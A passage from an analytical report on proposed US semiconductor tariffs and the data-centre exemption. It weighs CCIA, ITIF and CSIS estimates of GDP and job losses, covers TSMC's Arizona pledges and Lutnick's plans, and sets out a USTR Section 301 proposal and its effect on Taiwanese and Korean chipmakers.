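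CCIA applies that 20% to about $2.25 trillion of construction planned for 2026 to 2030, which gives $450 billion in lost investment, or $90 billion a year. It assumes each dollar of lost investment lowers GDP by a dollar, so GDP would be 0.29% lower. Using a standard rule of thumb linking output to unemployment, it estimates that this would mean 243,000 fewer jobs.

The estimated annual loss of $90 billion depends most on the assumption that developers who borrow would abandon 40% of their plans. CCIA argues that the extra cost would take most of their expected profit, which is plausible, but it does not derive the 40% from data on past projects. If these developers abandoned 20% instead, the loss would fall to $63 billion.

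The study also counts projects postponed beyond 2030 as losses, although they would add to GDP later. It leaves out any new chip factories the tariff might encourage, as well as the revenue from the duty. The government would collect about $56 billion a year on the 80% of construction that went ahead, which it could spend or use to cut other taxes.

CCIA also modelled milder versions of the tariff:

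| Tariff on data-centre equipment | Rise in construction costs | Annual GDP loss | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | $90 billion | 243,000 |
| 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% | $45 billion | 122,000 |
| 25%, with servers exempt | 4.7% | $36 billion | 98,000 |
| 10%, with servers exempt | 1.9% | $16 billion | 43,000 |

Exempting servers would reduce the cost more than cutting the rate to 10%, because most imported chips for data centres arrive inside finished machines.

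In October CCIA doubled its main estimate to about $180 billion a year and 474,000 jobs. It still put the rise in construction costs at 15.6%. The main estimate grew because companies had planned much more building, and because CCIA moved the period it covered to 2027–2031.

Two think tanks reached figures of similar size. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* estimates that a 25% tariff on all chips would reduce GDP by a cumulative $1.6 trillion over ten years. The estimate includes the effect on every industry that uses chips, so it is not directly comparable with CCIA's figure.

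CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, which CCIA funded, estimates that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion in costs by 2030. The same method would give about $360 billion for a 25% tariff. But the brief also says that the United States imports only 60% of the chips it uses, which would reduce that estimate to about $216 billion.

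The CSIS brief also found that the tariff would add little to the cost of data centres if Trump exempted companies that had committed to manufacture in the United States. This less alarming finding matters more for predicting the second phase, because Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud companies have all made such commitments.

### The administration's case for a wider tariff

Lutnick wants tariffs to bring chip production to the United States. "They're going to be built in America," he said in September, as quoted in International Business Times' *Lutnick Confirms Trump Admin Is Working On Tariffs On Key Industry* (2026). On this view, data centres give the tariffs the most leverage because they buy so many advanced chips. Permanently exempting them would remove much of the pressure on manufacturers to move.

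The administration can cite TSMC's investment in Arizona. By late November, the company had pledged $265 billion for its site there, according to *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026). At a ceremony with Trump on 4 December, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reports that this could bring the total to $365 billion. The White House said the project would create more than 100,000 direct jobs, according to *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (EconoTimes, 2026).

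These announcements do not show how much of the money the tariff threat attracted. TSMC was already building in Arizona before the chip investigation began, with American subsidies and American customers who wanted more chips than it could make. Pledges also take years to become production, since an American chip factory needs more than three years on average from permitting to first output, according to CSIS. TSMC's finance chief said in July that the company faced "physical constraints", including a shortage of construction workers, according to *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

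Whether a 25% duty would change where companies make chips depends partly on the chips' customs value. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said that a chip costs 50% more to produce in Arizona than in Taiwan. Suppose a processor costs $100 to make in Taiwan and $150 in Arizona, and Nvidia sells it for $400. The duty would be $25 if the customs value equalled the Taiwan production cost, and $100 if it equalled the sale price. The first is half the $50 extra cost of making the chip in Arizona, and the second is twice that cost.

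As a compromise, CSIS proposes exempting data-centre chips for five years, then introducing tariffs in stages as American factories reach set levels of output. This would keep some pressure on manufacturers without taxing buyers before they had a domestic supplier.

### Plans for the second phase

On 27 August Politico reported, citing eight unnamed people, that the administration was considering tariffs on laptops, games consoles and data-centre servers. Tom's Hardware, relaying the report, said Lutnick favoured letting each company import a certain volume of chips duty-free, based on how much production it had committed to the United States. Commerce officials had said privately that January's exemptions might not carry over. They were also discussing a phase-in period, and the plan could still change.

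Lutnick confirmed the general approach on CNBC on 2 September. He promised a "targeted" and "thoughtful" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would not pay the tariff, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes a broad tariff that would exempt companies that commit to American manufacturing. The difference between producing and committing matters to a company whose American factory will not open for several years.

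The January exemption depends on how the buyer uses a chip, while Lutnick's plan would base relief on who manufactures it. Trump could therefore end the data-centre exemption and still leave many AI processors untaxed, because TSMC makes them and has a large allowance. The duty would fall more heavily on chips from companies with few American factories.

In November the administration proposed a separate set of tariffs that would spare most data-centre equipment. The USTR (2026), the president's trade office, found under Section 301 that unfair policies in 14 economies had led to excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed capping the tariffs at 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). None would take effect before a hearing on 25 January 2027.

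*301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that for Taiwan the proposal excludes servers, processing units, networking equipment and chips. It covers power supplies, batteries and fans unless they are for civil aircraft. A complete server rack could therefore enter without the new duty, while a company assembling the same rack in Texas would pay up to 15%, or 25% under an alternative proposal, on the power supplies and fans it imported from Taiwan. That would favour assembly abroad, whereas Lutnick wants it done in the United States.

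The list of excluded goods includes products that the United States cannot easily get elsewhere and products on which a tariff could harm the wider economy. Servers are on the list, which suggests that trade officials accept part of CCIA's argument. But the proposal also excludes semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them, so it does not stop Trump from taxing them in the second phase.

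South Korean chips are in the same position. USTR named them as an example of excess capacity but excluded them from the new duty because of Section 232, according to *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times. The main tariff risk for Samsung and SK hynix, the world's two largest memory-chip makers, is therefore the second phase.

*Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that, after the TSMC ceremony on 4 December, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. He has not ordered such a tariff, and it would be hard to reconcile with the promise to treat South Korea no worse than Taiwan. Even a much lower tariff on Korean memory could raise costs for American data centres, because AI processors need large amounts of memory.

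SK hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package the fast memory used in AI chips, but does not expect mass production there until the second half of 2029. Its subsidiary Solidigm has dropped a plan to spend about $45 billion on two memory factories in New York. Solidigm had counted on revenue from an expanded factory in Dalian, China, to help pay for them, but the US government had not granted SK hynix the export licences it needed to send American chipmaking equipment there.
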